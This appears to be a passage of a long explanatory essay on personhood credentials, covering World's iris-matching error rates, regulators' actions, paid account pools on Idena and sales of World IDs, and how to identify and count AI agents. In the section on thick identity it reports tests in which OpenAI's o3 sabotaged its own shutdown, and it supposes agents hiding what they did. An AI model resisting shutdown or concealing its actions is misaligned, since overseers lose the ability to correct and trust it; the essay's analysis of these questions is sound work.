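Even a tiny error rate matters when the system compares each newcomer with millions of people. Let *f* be the probability that the codes of two strangers match. The probability that a newcomer matches none of the *N* people already enrolled is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 20 million people enrolled, this is about 2% if *f* is one in a billion and 0.002% if *f* is one in a trillion.

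The white paper gives single-eye error rates for three systems. The rates for World's own system are a cautious early estimate of its performance outdoors, while those for Daugman's method and an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC are published results. The error rates for two eyes together depend heavily on whether the system counts a match in either eye as a match or requires both eyes to match. The table applies the single-eye rates to 20 million enrolled people, on the assumption that errors in the two eyes are independent.

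| System: false match rate and missed match rate per eye | Newcomer wrongly refused if either eye is enough | Newcomer wrongly refused if both eyes must match | Repeat enrolment missed if both eyes must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's early estimate: 1 in 1 million; 0.5% | almost 100% | 0.002% | 1% |
| Daugman: 1.1 in 10 million; 0.014% | 99% | 0.00002% | 0.03% |
| NEC: 1 in 100 million; 4.5% | 33% | 0.0000002% | 9% |

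The white paper concludes that a system for billions of people must require both eyes to match, and that World's algorithm performed about as well as Daugman's at the time of writing. If so, wrongful refusals should be negligible at World's present size. Even at the early estimate of the error rate, about 200 people would have been wrongly refused by the time 20 million had enrolled. But the number of pairs of people grows with the square of enrolment, so the same error rate would have produced about 32 million wrongful refusals with 8 billion people enrolled.

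Requiring both eyes to match also makes cheating easier, because a repeat applicant gets through if either one doesn't. The chance of getting through rises with the number of attempts but doesn't depend on how many people have enrolled. At 1% per attempt, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The independence assumption is doubtful. *IREX 10*, an ongoing test of iris software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finds that misses tend to happen when people blink, move or look away. This spoils both images at once, and a cheat could do any of these things on purpose. The Orb can reject poor images, but then some honest people will need several tries.

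Outside tests give mixed support to the very low rates. In an encouraging test, Daugman compared 632,500 images from a border-crossing programme with one another, about 200 billion comparisons, and found a false match rate below 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. At that rate, a system with 20 million people enrolled would wrongly refuse fewer than 1 newcomer in 10,000, even if it checked only one eye. Daugman's rate is also far lower than the one the white paper gives for his method, probably in large part because he used a stricter threshold.

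In 2018 NIST tested algorithms on a database of 160,000 people. With the threshold set so that 1 in 1,000 people outside the database were wrongly matched to someone in it, the best algorithm missed 1 in 150 enrolled people. That is roughly 6 false matches per billion comparisons. At that rate, World would wrongly refuse about 12% of newcomers once it had 20 million people enrolled. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but World would then miss more repeat enrolments.

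Neither test used World's camera, which according to the white paper has more than ten times the resolution of typical iris scanners. World's own tests don't settle the question either. The *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD* for its open-source algorithm compares it with entrants in a 2005 evaluation and finds it at least as good as the commercial algorithms of that time. Testers would need trillions of comparisons to measure an error rate of one in a trillion directly. World has made that many while enrolling people, but when it refuses someone, it often can't tell whether she was trying to enrol twice or was falsely matched, because the system has no names to check. Ana would have trouble appealing for the same reason, since her passport couldn't prove that the earlier eye belonged to someone else.

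Cheats may also find it easier to attack other parts of the system. The white paper acknowledges that false acceptances depend largely on how well the Orb detects fake eyes. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists a software flaw that "Allows Multiple Sign-Ups", a missing check in a component meant to prove that someone has split an iris code correctly.

### What regulators objected to

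BayLDA's investigation centred on a conflict between privacy law and the uniqueness check. World asked for Ana's consent to check her code when she enrolled. It then kept the code to check everyone who enrolled after her, relying on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud rather than on her consent, and gave her no way to have the code deleted. In December 2024 BayLDA decided that keeping the code also required her explicit consent, and that she had a right to have it erased. It also reprimanded World for the readable database and ordered it to delete data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis.

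World reasonably objected that deletion would defeat the purpose of the system. If Ana deletes her code and enrols again, she escapes her bans, just as she would after replacing a lost secret. World could cancel her old key to stop her having two working credentials at once, but that would not restore her bans. It could make her wait a year before enrolling again, but it would have to keep her code to enforce the wait. World did let users cancel their World ID and have their codes deleted for about five weeks in spring 2024. When it moved to split storage, it took the view that the shares were not personal data and that it had no duty to delete them.

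World also argued more broadly that iris codes are not personal data, because nothing links them to a World ID, a name or any other identifier. It said they are not biometric data in the law's special sense either, because it uses them only to check that someone is new, not to find out who they are. The regulators seem to have the better argument on this second point, since European law counts data as biometric if they allow the unique identification of a person, and World ID works only if it can single Ana out when she returns. Splitting the codes greatly reduces what a thief or a curious employee could learn, but it doesn't change this requirement.

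BeInCrypto's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete User Iris Scans* reported that World appealed and said the ruling addressed outdated practices. The orders take effect only once the decision is final. It covers the version with two related holders and leaves a detailed technical examination of split storage to separate proceedings, so it doesn't settle whether today's design is lawful.

Spain acted earlier, in March 2024, when the AEPD banned World for three months from collecting or using personal data, after complaints that it had scanned minors, informed people poorly and not let them withdraw consent. Spain's National Court backed the agency, according to IAPP's *Spain's National Court backs AEPD's Worldcoin decision* (2024). In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month. It pointed to the new storage system and said it would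 try offering users subscriptions and local services instead of cryptocurrency.

The AEPD replied in February with a formal warning. It thought the iris code might still be biometric data, and that the company's assessment had not resolved whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, which includes considering alternatives without biometrics. It also found no explanation of the legal basis in the company's published policies. As PPC Land points out, the warning is neither a fine nor a finding that World broke the law. It did delay the company's relaunch in Spain, which MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reported three days later.

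Colombia has gone furthest. In October 2025, its regulator ordered World to close permanently in the country, where nearly two million users had registered, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. Moss (2026) reports in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* that the regulator confirmed the order in June 2026 and that no further appeal is possible. World must delete all the iris codes it collected there. The regulator objected that people paid for a scan have not consented freely, and held that splitting data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single someone out.

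Payment has caused trouble elsewhere too. Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying for scans in January 2025. That May, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data collected there, partly because payment had induced people to consent. Indonesia suspended World the same month over problems with its local registration. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* still listed Brazil and Kenya among the places with bans or enforcement action, along with Spain, Germany, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea.

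World can stop paying people and explain itself better, but it would find it much harder to satisfy a regulator that insists on full deletion. A system that deletes all of a person's data on request can't guarantee that each person enrols only once.

### A badge on a video call

World has moved into business uses where uniqueness matters less. In October 2026 it announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting its technology. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes a blue badge on Zoom calls that indicates participants are human and are who they claim to be.

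The badge supports the first claim much better than the second. According to World's April 2026 announcement, the Zoom feature compares three images: the signed image that the Orb took at enrolment, a live selfie from the participant's phone, and the video frame that others on the call can see. If all three match, that is good evidence that the person who enrolled at the Orb is present now. A fraudster using a deepfake of Ana's face would also need her phone and a way to fool the selfie check. The feature analyses only video, so it does not verify the voice, and a real person may be reading out a script that an AI wrote.

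Ana never gave the Orb her name, so the badge can't confirm it. A fraudster with a valid World ID could join a call under the name of a company's finance director and pass all three comparisons with his own face. To catch him, someone must already have linked the director's name to a particular World ID. The financial firms could readily do this for their own staff, because they will keep Orbs in their offices and know whom they employ. An outside client would need some other proof of identity.

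## When someone else controls a person's credential

An issuer can enrol everyone exactly once and still not know who uses the credentials afterwards. Suppose Ben passes every check in person and then sells the secret on his phone to a stranger. The issuer has made no mistake, but the stranger can use Ben's pseudonym at every site. If the stranger buys secrets from a thousand people, he can pass as a thousand independent participants.

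*Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, distinguishes two kinds of Sybil resistance. A system has *de jure* Sybil resistance if it keeps out bots and duplicate accounts, and *de facto* Sybil resistance if it also keeps out real people whose accounts someone else runs. The paper's evidence comes from Idena, the blockchain network that tests all its members at the same moment, and runs from the network's launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, which makes their unflattering results about the network more credible.

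### Idena's test and the people paid to take it

Every one to three weeks, at an hour announced in advance, Idena's members had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other members. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story. An account reached full "human" status after passing four tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes, that a few quick people managed two accounts and very few managed three. Bots did not pass the tests in this period, although by August 2022 Idena was adding noise to the pictures to hinder image-recognition software.

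Idena's members earned tokens by passing tests and by running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. Idena aimed to give each person one vote and an equal reward. To discourage people from selling their accounts, it locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, which the holder could withdraw only by closing the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore close the account after the sale and take the stake, leaving the buyer with nothing. The buyer also needed someone to pass the next test.

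These rules discouraged outright sales, so operators paid people to keep taking the tests instead. The first signs were in Idena's public transaction records, where many accounts sent their earnings to the same address at the same time, as if one program held all their keys. Then people found modified copies of Idena's software that hid the key from the person taking the test. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for local currency.

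Ohlhaver and colleagues use the term "puppeteers" for operators who control other people's accounts. Some of the puppeteers' participants never knew that their account had a key, and others had the key but didn't understand what it was for. Idena added watermarks to its test to alert these participants, with little effect.

In March 2021 Idena began letting members openly attach their accounts to a pool, which ran one node for all of them and had one vote in total. The operator no longer needed their private keys to do this, so any remaining key-sharing looked more suspicious. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, they found accounts joining or closing simultaneously or one right after another, and stakes going to the operator when accounts closed. In nearly all of them, accounts had also given the operator what they earned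 before joining, when the operator had provided no service. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools had 23 separate operators.

In May 2022 these 23 operators, less than 0.6% of the network's independent parties, controlled at least 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The table shows the whole network on 7 May, including pools that the researchers did not examine individually.

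| Accounts | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On their own | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In pools of up to about 15 | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In larger pools | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

There is strong evidence that operators held participants' keys but weaker evidence that they exploited people, because a cooperative whose members knowingly gave their keys to a manager would produce the same transactions. Operators said they were providing a service, and that some participants who had learned how Idena worked came back to them. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that a large, honest custody business would have left traces, such as advertisements and complaints, and they found none. They add that two operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people to take the tests. The lack of complaints could mean that participants were content, but a video from an Egyptian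 operator showed children taking part, perhaps thinking it was a game. Whether or not people were exploited, hundreds of accounts controlled by one operator do not represent hundreds of independent participants.

Pools displaced people who ran their own accounts, whose share of the network fell from 62% to 27% in less than a year. The pools did not gain control of the vote, because operators had accepted a single vote per pool in return for lower running costs. Zen (2022) warned in *IIP-3*, an Idena improvement proposal, that a large pool could get around this limit by releasing many accounts at once, which would immediately regain their votes and could vote together. Idena later made released accounts wait three test rounds before voting again, and Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no operator try the tactic.

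### The price of a credential

People have reason to sell or rent out a credential when someone offers more than they stand to lose, including future income, access to services and the risk of being blamed for what the buyer does. A buyer can offer that much because many credentials together are often worth more than the same number held separately.

Suppose each account on a network like Idena earns $6 per round, running a node costs $4, and Ben values the time the test takes at $1. If he manages his own account, he is $1 better off. An operator who pools accounts offers him $2.50 to take the test and handles everything else. Ben accepts because this leaves him $1.50 better off. The operator would lose 50 cents if Ben's account were the only one in the pool, but makes $3,496 per round with a thousand accounts sharing one node.

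Ohlhaver and colleagues give the general formula for an operator's profit. An operator with *a* accounts who has to run a node for each one makes *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*), where *c* and *m* are the rewards from tests and from running a node, *t* is the cost of the participant's time and *n* is the cost of a node. If all the accounts share a node, the profit is *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*. Idena's decision to allow open pools therefore made them more profitable as well as visible. In the example, the operator of a thousand accounts would have lost $500 per round if each account had needed its own node.

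The real margins may have been much larger, though what operators paid people is unknown. The median reward was $14 per round, while typical pay was about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two of the countries where operators recruited. At the Indonesian rate, fifteen minutes of someone's time would cost 18 cents, leaving a profit of $13.82 per account. But few people would turn up at a fixed hour for 18 cents, and operators also had to find and manage them, so the profit was probably well below that.

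Votes are especially attractive to buy in bulk. If 10,000 people vote on how to spend $100,000, Ben's vote will almost never change the result, and he might sell it for $5. If 2,000 coordinated votes are usually enough to win, a buyer who pays $5 for each can control the $100,000 for $10,000.

Service-specific pseudonyms can make renting even cheaper. Ben may never use a certain ticket site, so his one permitted account there is worth nothing to him. He can open it and hand over the login while keeping his secret and his accounts everywhere else.

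### Sales of World IDs

World's credentials were on sale before its official launch. In May 2023 a Chinese outlet reported prices as low as $30, and the company acknowledged the problem and promised countermeasures, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). The reports said that buyers in China, where World did not operate, were getting iris data from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The company told Gizmodo that the sellers were passing verified World IDs, rather than iris data, to other people's apps. This can happen even when the iris check works correctly, because the Orb links a person's eyes to whichever app's code they show it, and that app may be on a buyer's phone.

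The Defiant's *Worldcoin pilots face auth account verification to prevent fraud* reported the company's estimate that there had been only "a few hundred instances" among 1.7 million sign-ups. That would be about one in several thousand, far below the share of accounts that operators controlled on Idena. But the two figures are hard to compare. Researchers worked out Idena's from public transactions, whereas World's is an estimate by a company with an interest in a low number, and it covers sales, not continuing paid arrangements. Unlinkable pseudonyms also make pools harder to find, because services can't compare records to see which accounts act together.

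The trade continued after the launch. In August 2024, officers seized more than 200 mobile phones while investigating the sale of Worldcoin accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested* (2024). Their preliminary findings were that three of the men recruited people to sign up, then paid them cash to take over their accounts and tokens. The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) reported that seven people were under investigation by September. The suspected offence in the August arrests was providing payment services without a licence, so the same law might not cover a similar trade that involved no tokens.

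### What the remedies cost honest users

**Repeated face checks** make a one-off sale less useful. World's Face Auth compares a selfie with the image from the Orb, and the whole process runs on the user's phone, according to a company release in The Manila Times (2024). Someone who bought a World ID for $30 would then need the seller's face for every check. If the seller charges $1 for a weekly check, a thousand accounts cost an extra $52,000 a year. That would ruin many spam businesses, but sellers can be paid to take selfies, as Idena's participants were paid to solve puzzles. World also concedes in its white paper, as Ohlhaver and colleagues point out, that nobody can fully trust the user's phone to run the right code or supply a genuine camera image.

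Liveness checks require honest users to interrupt what they are doing, own a suitable phone and hope that the software still recognises them after an illness or injury. Frequent checks are particularly awkward for people who use AI agents, since an agent is meant to work while its user is away. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World now offers tools that combine liveness checks with agent verification. A check at the start of a task can show that the right person was there, but not who gives the agent instructions an hour later.

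**Key recovery** lets sellers cheat buyers, which lowers the price that buyers will pay. If Ben can return to the issuer, cancel the key he sold and get a new one, the buyer's key may stop working at any time. Something similar seems to have happened on Idena, where an operator complained of theft after a participant apparently obtained an account's key and took the stake and the pooled rewards. But recovery doesn't help people who don't know they have a key, and buyers can adapt by paying in instalments.

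Recovery also lets thieves take an honest user's credential by fooling the recovery check. If recovery replaces the secret behind Ben's pseudonyms, he escapes his bans, as he would after losing his phone. A better design keeps a lasting secret for pseudonyms and uses a separate, replaceable key to authorise their use. World added key rotation in its April 2026 redesign, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*.

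**Stakes** work like recovery because they give the seller something to take back, but they protect only sellers who have the key. On Idena, puppeteers also had the key, so they could collect the stakes themselves. Honest users risked losing money by accident. A new member who missed a test because of a power cut lost the whole stake, as did anyone below full "human" status who failed a test.

**Limits on earnings** reduce what a buyer can make from each credential, which makes accounts less worth renting. They are probably the best protection for services that can impose them. The limit may have to be very low, since Idena's rewards of about $2 per round were still enough to pay people in Russia or Indonesia. A global scheme that paid too little to attract operators would also pay too little to help the poor people it was meant for.

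Cryptographers have also proposed proofs that a holder has unrestricted use of a key, which are meant to stop people from selling binding promises to vote a certain way. Ohlhaver and colleagues object that such a proof shows only that someone has full use of the key, and that this may be the person controlling the credential rather than the person it was issued to.

### Idena after May 2022

Idena's remaining independent members used their voting majority to change the rules. *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) proposed basing part of each account's reward on its stake raised to the power 0.9, and *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) extended this to the rewards for running the blockchain. Ohlhaver and colleagues date the change of direction to May 2022. The network approved a software upgrade for the new staking model on 29 August, according to AlexaBlockchain's *IDENA's Quadratic staking brings higher returns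 for smaller investors* (2022).

When every account earned the same reward, 1,400 accounts earned 1,400 times as much as one. Under the new formula, splitting a fixed sum among 1,400 accounts earns only about twice as much as keeping it in one, because 1,400 × (1/1,400)^0.9 is about 2.06. An operator still gains from having many accounts, but now needs capital as well as cheap labour.

The new rules also made rewards less equal. *IIP-5* modeled one past round and estimated that the rules would raise the total paid to people running their own nodes from about 28,000 to 110,000 tokens, and cut the largest pools' own share from 241,000 to 164,000. But two thirds of the people with their own nodes had small stakes, and in the model their average reward fell slightly, from 46 tokens to 44, while the three richest went from 49 tokens each to 3,655.

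*IIP-11* (midenaio, 2023) reported that by June 2023 no pool of 1,400 accounts remained. The network had shrunk from a peak of 15,778 accounts to 1,639. Paid participants probably made up much of the loss, but it is unclear how many independent members also left or how much the token's falling price contributed. *IIP-11* warned that an attacker could still pay people to validate accounts and run each account separately so that it kept its vote. Idena had begun with one vote per person, but the proposal would ignore votes from accounts with small stakes, which at the time meant less than 323 tokens. About half of all accounts fell below that threshold, although most of those already had no separate vote.

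Some of the protections also hindered ordinary members. The waiting period for leaving a pool had made it hard for them to move their stakes from a stranger's pool to one run by friends or family, so Zen (2022), in *IIP-8*, proposed relaxing it. People kept finding new ways to profit. According to midenaio (2023), in *IIP-12*, some collected a large reward for accepting an invitation, closed the account to cash out, and looked for another invitation.

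### Who answers for a rented account

A valid personhood credential doesn't show who decided what the account would do. If an AI agent posts a libel from an account opened with Ben's credential, Ben may have instructed the agent, rented the account to the person who did, or never known that the account existed.

The Singapore Police Force warned the public that anyone who lets others use their account "will be held liable" if those people commit crimes with it. Such liability seems reasonable as a deterrent to people who knowingly sell their accounts, who may also be the only people a victim can find. It would be unfair to Idena's participants who never saw a key, and absurd for the children. Holding the enrolled person responsible by default is easier to defend if they can escape liability by showing that someone else controlled the credential. Evidence of that has to come from outside the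 credential, such as payments, messages to recruits or a stack of seized phones.

A site that knows its users only by pseudonym can't hold anyone liable in this sense, but it can ban the account. The ban then applies to the person who enrolled. Ben, who got $2.50, can never open another account there, while an operator with 1,400 accounts loses only one.

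## What counts as one AI agent

A ban on Ben's pseudonym may be unfair, but it is clear whom it affects, because there is only one Ben. It is less clear what a ban on an AI agent covers, because the operator can restart the same program under a new name, or keep the name and replace the model behind it. To enforce the ban, a site needs a rule for deciding which later programs count as the banned agent. An investigator who wants to know which agent made a booking needs a similar rule.

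### What an identifier could name

Suppose the assistant that overspent Ana's money has the identifier A-17. This could refer to at least seven things.

| A-17 names | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produced | Every number | Instructions, memory, tools, user and operator |
| A model version | The developer's label | All of the above, and the weights if the developer updates them under the same label |
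| A running instance, meaning a program on particular machines | The program, from start to stop | The conversations it handles |
| A session | The user and the history of the conversation | The machines, and sometimes the model |
| A configuration of prompt, memory and tools | The recorded set-up | The model, and the memory as it grows |
| A cryptographic key | The key | Everything else, including who holds it |
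| A legal entity | The registered person or company | All the software and, for a company, its staff and owners |

*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) reports a classification by Douglas and colleagues that also includes a model's lineage and character.

A running instance is a poor match for what Ana thinks she is talking to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles several people's conversations at once. Of the parts of such a system that might count as a mind, they favour the model's work on one conversation, wherever it runs. As a model reads, it stores internal values for each word or word fragment and uses them in later predictions, which links those predictions to the earlier text. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, draws on 64,000 such links to predict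 what follows the first hundred fragments. If a different model takes over halfway, it doesn't inherit the stored values, so Beckmann and Butlin would count a new individual. The philosopher David Chalmers would count the whole conversation as one individual. Ana's complaint doesn't depend on who is right, as long as the record shows when the model changed.

An agent's configuration is easy to change. According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a language-model agent typically consists of a prompt describing what the agent is, other context and a request to act. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent named Alice, whose name may be only the word "Alice" in its prompt, in which case anyone who can edit the prompt can rename the agent.

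Keys last longer, but many organisations don't give each agent its own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them. A shared key identifies a group of agents at best.

### Four hard cases

The next table applies the seven candidates to four cases. In the first, the repairs company copies Ana's assistant three times mid-conversation so that four assistants can look for plumbers at once.

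| A-17 names | Agent copied three times | New model behind an old key | Sub-agent that lives 20 milliseconds | Two companies, same model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One agent | A different agent | Its parent, if they share a model | One agent |
| Version | One | Different, if the label changes | Its parent, if they share a version | One |
| Running instance | Four, if each runs separately | Different | A separate agent | At least two |
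| Session | Four with a shared past | Disputed | A separate agent | One per conversation |
| Configuration | One, until their memories diverge | The same agent | Separate, if it has its own prompt | One, unless memory or tools differ |
| Key | One, if they share it | The same | Usually its parent | Two |
| Legal entity | One | The same | Its parent | Two |

If the four copies share a key and each may spend £150, they can spend £600 between them, and the signatures won't show which copy made which booking. The company needs one budget for the whole group and a separate label for each copy.

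If the company puts a new model behind an old key, it should still have to honour bookings made under that key, or it could escape its debts by changing models. But customers who trusted A-17 because of a good year would now be relying on software with no record. A key can therefore be a suitable unit for assigning debts without being suitable for tracking reputation.

A sub-agent that runs for 20 milliseconds may be gone before anyone can register it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering agents on a blockchain, and in its worked example an entry takes about four minutes (20 blocks of 12 seconds) to become final. It makes more sense for the parent agent to record what the sub-agent did, and for the parent's operator to answer for it.

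When two companies use the same model, the right unit depends on what went wrong. If one company told its staff to ignore customers' spending limits, banning the model would punish the other company for something it didn't do. If the model tends to lose track of spending limits, both companies need a warning.

### IDs for AI systems

No single candidate handles all four cases, so a useful identifier has to link several candidates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. Its basic unit is the instance, which is roughly a session, because the same system can behave differently with different users or after an attacker hijacks one conversation.

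Each ID has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the session. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for a start:

- a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its test results
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the sessions from which this one came, and of any that came from it.

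An ID could also include safety certificates or the name of the company running the system. Including the user's identity might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, and perhaps only the authorities should see it.

Each copy gets a new ID that links back to the original, and a session that combines two others links back to both. A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it. If someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further), the system part of the ID changes.

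In one of the paper's examples, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that tracing network addresses might produce the same result more slowly. A user could break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session, or avoid them by running the agents on their own computer.

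The recipient also has to know that an ID belongs to the agent presenting it. A signature protects against forged or altered IDs, but an attacker could attach a genuine ID to another agent's messages unless the issuer ties the ID to each output. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs, or use them to target particular agents and their users.

### Thin and thick identity

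Chan's links connect an agent to a person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this thin identity. They argue that the law will also need thick identity, which divides AI systems into lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals.

They illustrate the difference between thin and thick identity with a story set in 2030. A man lets his phone's assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and calls on models from other companies. Three months later the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Thin identity would reveal whose agent that was, while thick identity would settle whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

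The argument for thick identity has three premises:

1. Holding people liable will not prevent enough of the harm that agents cause.
2. Agents respond to incentives, so penalties on the agents themselves could prevent more of it.
3. A penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals.

It follows that the law must be able to tell which pieces of software share which goals.

**Holding people liable is not enough.** The responsible person may be dead, abroad, unable to pay or impossible to find. Arbel and colleagues are more concerned that nobody fully controls an agent's goals, which come from a mixture of training, instructions and circumstances. That would be a problem even if everyone were easy to sue. Careful users still can't predict all of an agent's decisions, and checking every one would cost more than the agent saves. They compare relying on thin identity alone to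 holding Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murders but never the employee.

But an operator can respond to liability without predicting a particular decision. If the repairs company had to pay for every overcharge regardless of fault, it could block payments above the customer's limit or withdraw the assistant. Compulsory insurance could pay when an operator can't. These measures would do little about operators nobody can find, so the premise is strongest for agents with no identifiable owner.

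**Agents respond to incentives.** Agents already switch methods when one is slow or blocked. Arbel and colleagues also built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change. Their claim requires only that agents pursue goals and take the downsides of their actions into account, not that they are conscious.

An agent can adapt to a consequence during a task more easily than it can take account of a penalty that may arrive months later. It would have to know about the penalty, expect to be caught, and still have goals for the penalty to set back. A session that ends once it has booked a plumber has no goals left to set back. An agent that expects a penalty may hide what it did instead of behaving better. Developers can also retrain a model or take away its tools, which may work better than fining it.

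Arbel and colleagues argue that technical fixes depend on thick identity too. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt stated that no other copy existed. These results suggest that a model's behavior depends partly on what it treats as itself, and that a few words in a prompt can change what that is. This is a problem for a law that needs stable units.

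**Penalties must affect the goals that drive the behavior.** Arbel and colleagues imagine Betty, whose identical twin gets the blame for everything either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister won't deter her. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. The number of agents the law should count therefore depends on how their goals are related.

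This is a persuasive test of whether a penalty will work, but it is hard to apply because agents with different goals can behave alike and nobody can yet reliably read goals from a model's weights. It may also be stricter than the law needs. Courts fine companies without working out which employees share which goals, and leave the company to control its staff. Arbel and colleagues' own remedy, a company run by AI systems and owned by people, relies on much the same idea. It creates a unit that has something to lose, and they expect coherent goals to develop inside it.

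### Responsibility without shared goals

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would start from whatever unit society finds it useful to hold responsible. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers and that can differ between kinds of entity. An AI agent could be allowed to make contracts and be subject to penalties without having the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. It must be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

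Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship's owner may be in another country or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

This approach makes the hard cases easier to handle. A court could hold one address responsible for all four copies of Ana's assistant, without asking whether their goals had diverged. It could also treat a 20-millisecond sub-agent as part of its parent, much as it treats a clerk's mistake as the company's.

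The comparison with ships is limited because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas a court that seizes one copy of a program may leave others running. Seizing the agent's money works only if it has some within the court's reach. Operators could also give each risky agent its own address and very little money, so that victims who sue recover little or nothing. Whoever defines the unit therefore has to decide which assets can be used to pay claims against it and when the operator must pay as well. For agents with known operators, this approach still seems more workable than sorting software by its goals. The story of the twins remains useful for checking whether a penalty on the chosen unit would deter anyone.

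### Limiting how many agents one party can run

Checks on people rely on things they can't duplicate. A person can't be in two places at once, but copies of a program can. Matching models is also weaker evidence than matching irises. If World finds the same iris pattern twice, someone is probably enrolling again, but a registry may find the same model twice because two honest companies have the same supplier. One operator may also be using two different models. Designers have suggested several substitutes for the checks used on people, which provide different kinds of evidence.

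**Model fingerprints** can be static or behavioural. A static fingerprint is a hash of the weights. It groups agents that share a model but can't tell them apart, as Ramil and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't stop one party from posing as many, because slightly changing a single weight produces a new hash.

A behavioural fingerprint compares how an agent acts now with how it acted before. Ramil and colleagues track measures such as response time and how often the agent refuses requests. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert when a response time differs from 200 by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. They prove that the system detects a swapped model, but only if the swap pushes at least one measure past its threshold. A model altered to leak one customer's address in every ten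 thousand conversations could go undetected.

Ramil and colleagues suggest tracking more measures to make evasion harder, but this also produces more false alarms. If readings follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% fall outside three standard deviations by chance. With eight independent measures, each check would flag about 2% of honest agents.

Even a perfect behavioural fingerprint might identify only a type of agent. Loi argues that people may be able to recognise a reply as typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, without knowing which system wrote it. Another model can imitate the style, and Claude can follow instructions to avoid it. Fingerprints are therefore more useful for detecting that an agent has changed than for counting agents.

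**Deposits** make each identity cost something. Ramil and colleagues rely on registration fees to stop attackers from creating identities in bulk, and describe these fees as prohibitive. But their threat model assumes that attackers can register identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. Their "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" theorem proves only that an attacker without an agent's key can't pass as that agent.

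Refundable deposits may deter even less. In the earlier example of a vote on how to spend $100,000, a buyer needed about 2,000 votes. If each voting agent had to deposit $10, an attacker would tie up $20,000 for a month, which costs about $83 at 5% annual interest. The deposits deter the attack only if someone can prove the coordination and confiscate the deposits. They are more useful for compensating victims, if they are large enough. If an agent with authority to trade $50,000 causes a large loss, a $10 deposit would cover almost none of it.

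**Hardware keys** stay inside a chip that is built not to release them. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce that a running instance is unique without tying it to hardware in some way. A chip prevents an operator from copying the key along with the agent, but copies running elsewhere can still send the chip messages to sign. An operator can also buy more chips, and an agent that moves to another data centre needs a new key. The method therefore counts chips rather than agents, which is useful if chips are expensive compared with what an operator can earn from an extra identity.

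**Operator statements** are the simplest substitute. The operator declares which agents it runs and for whom, so a site can count them all as one participant, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

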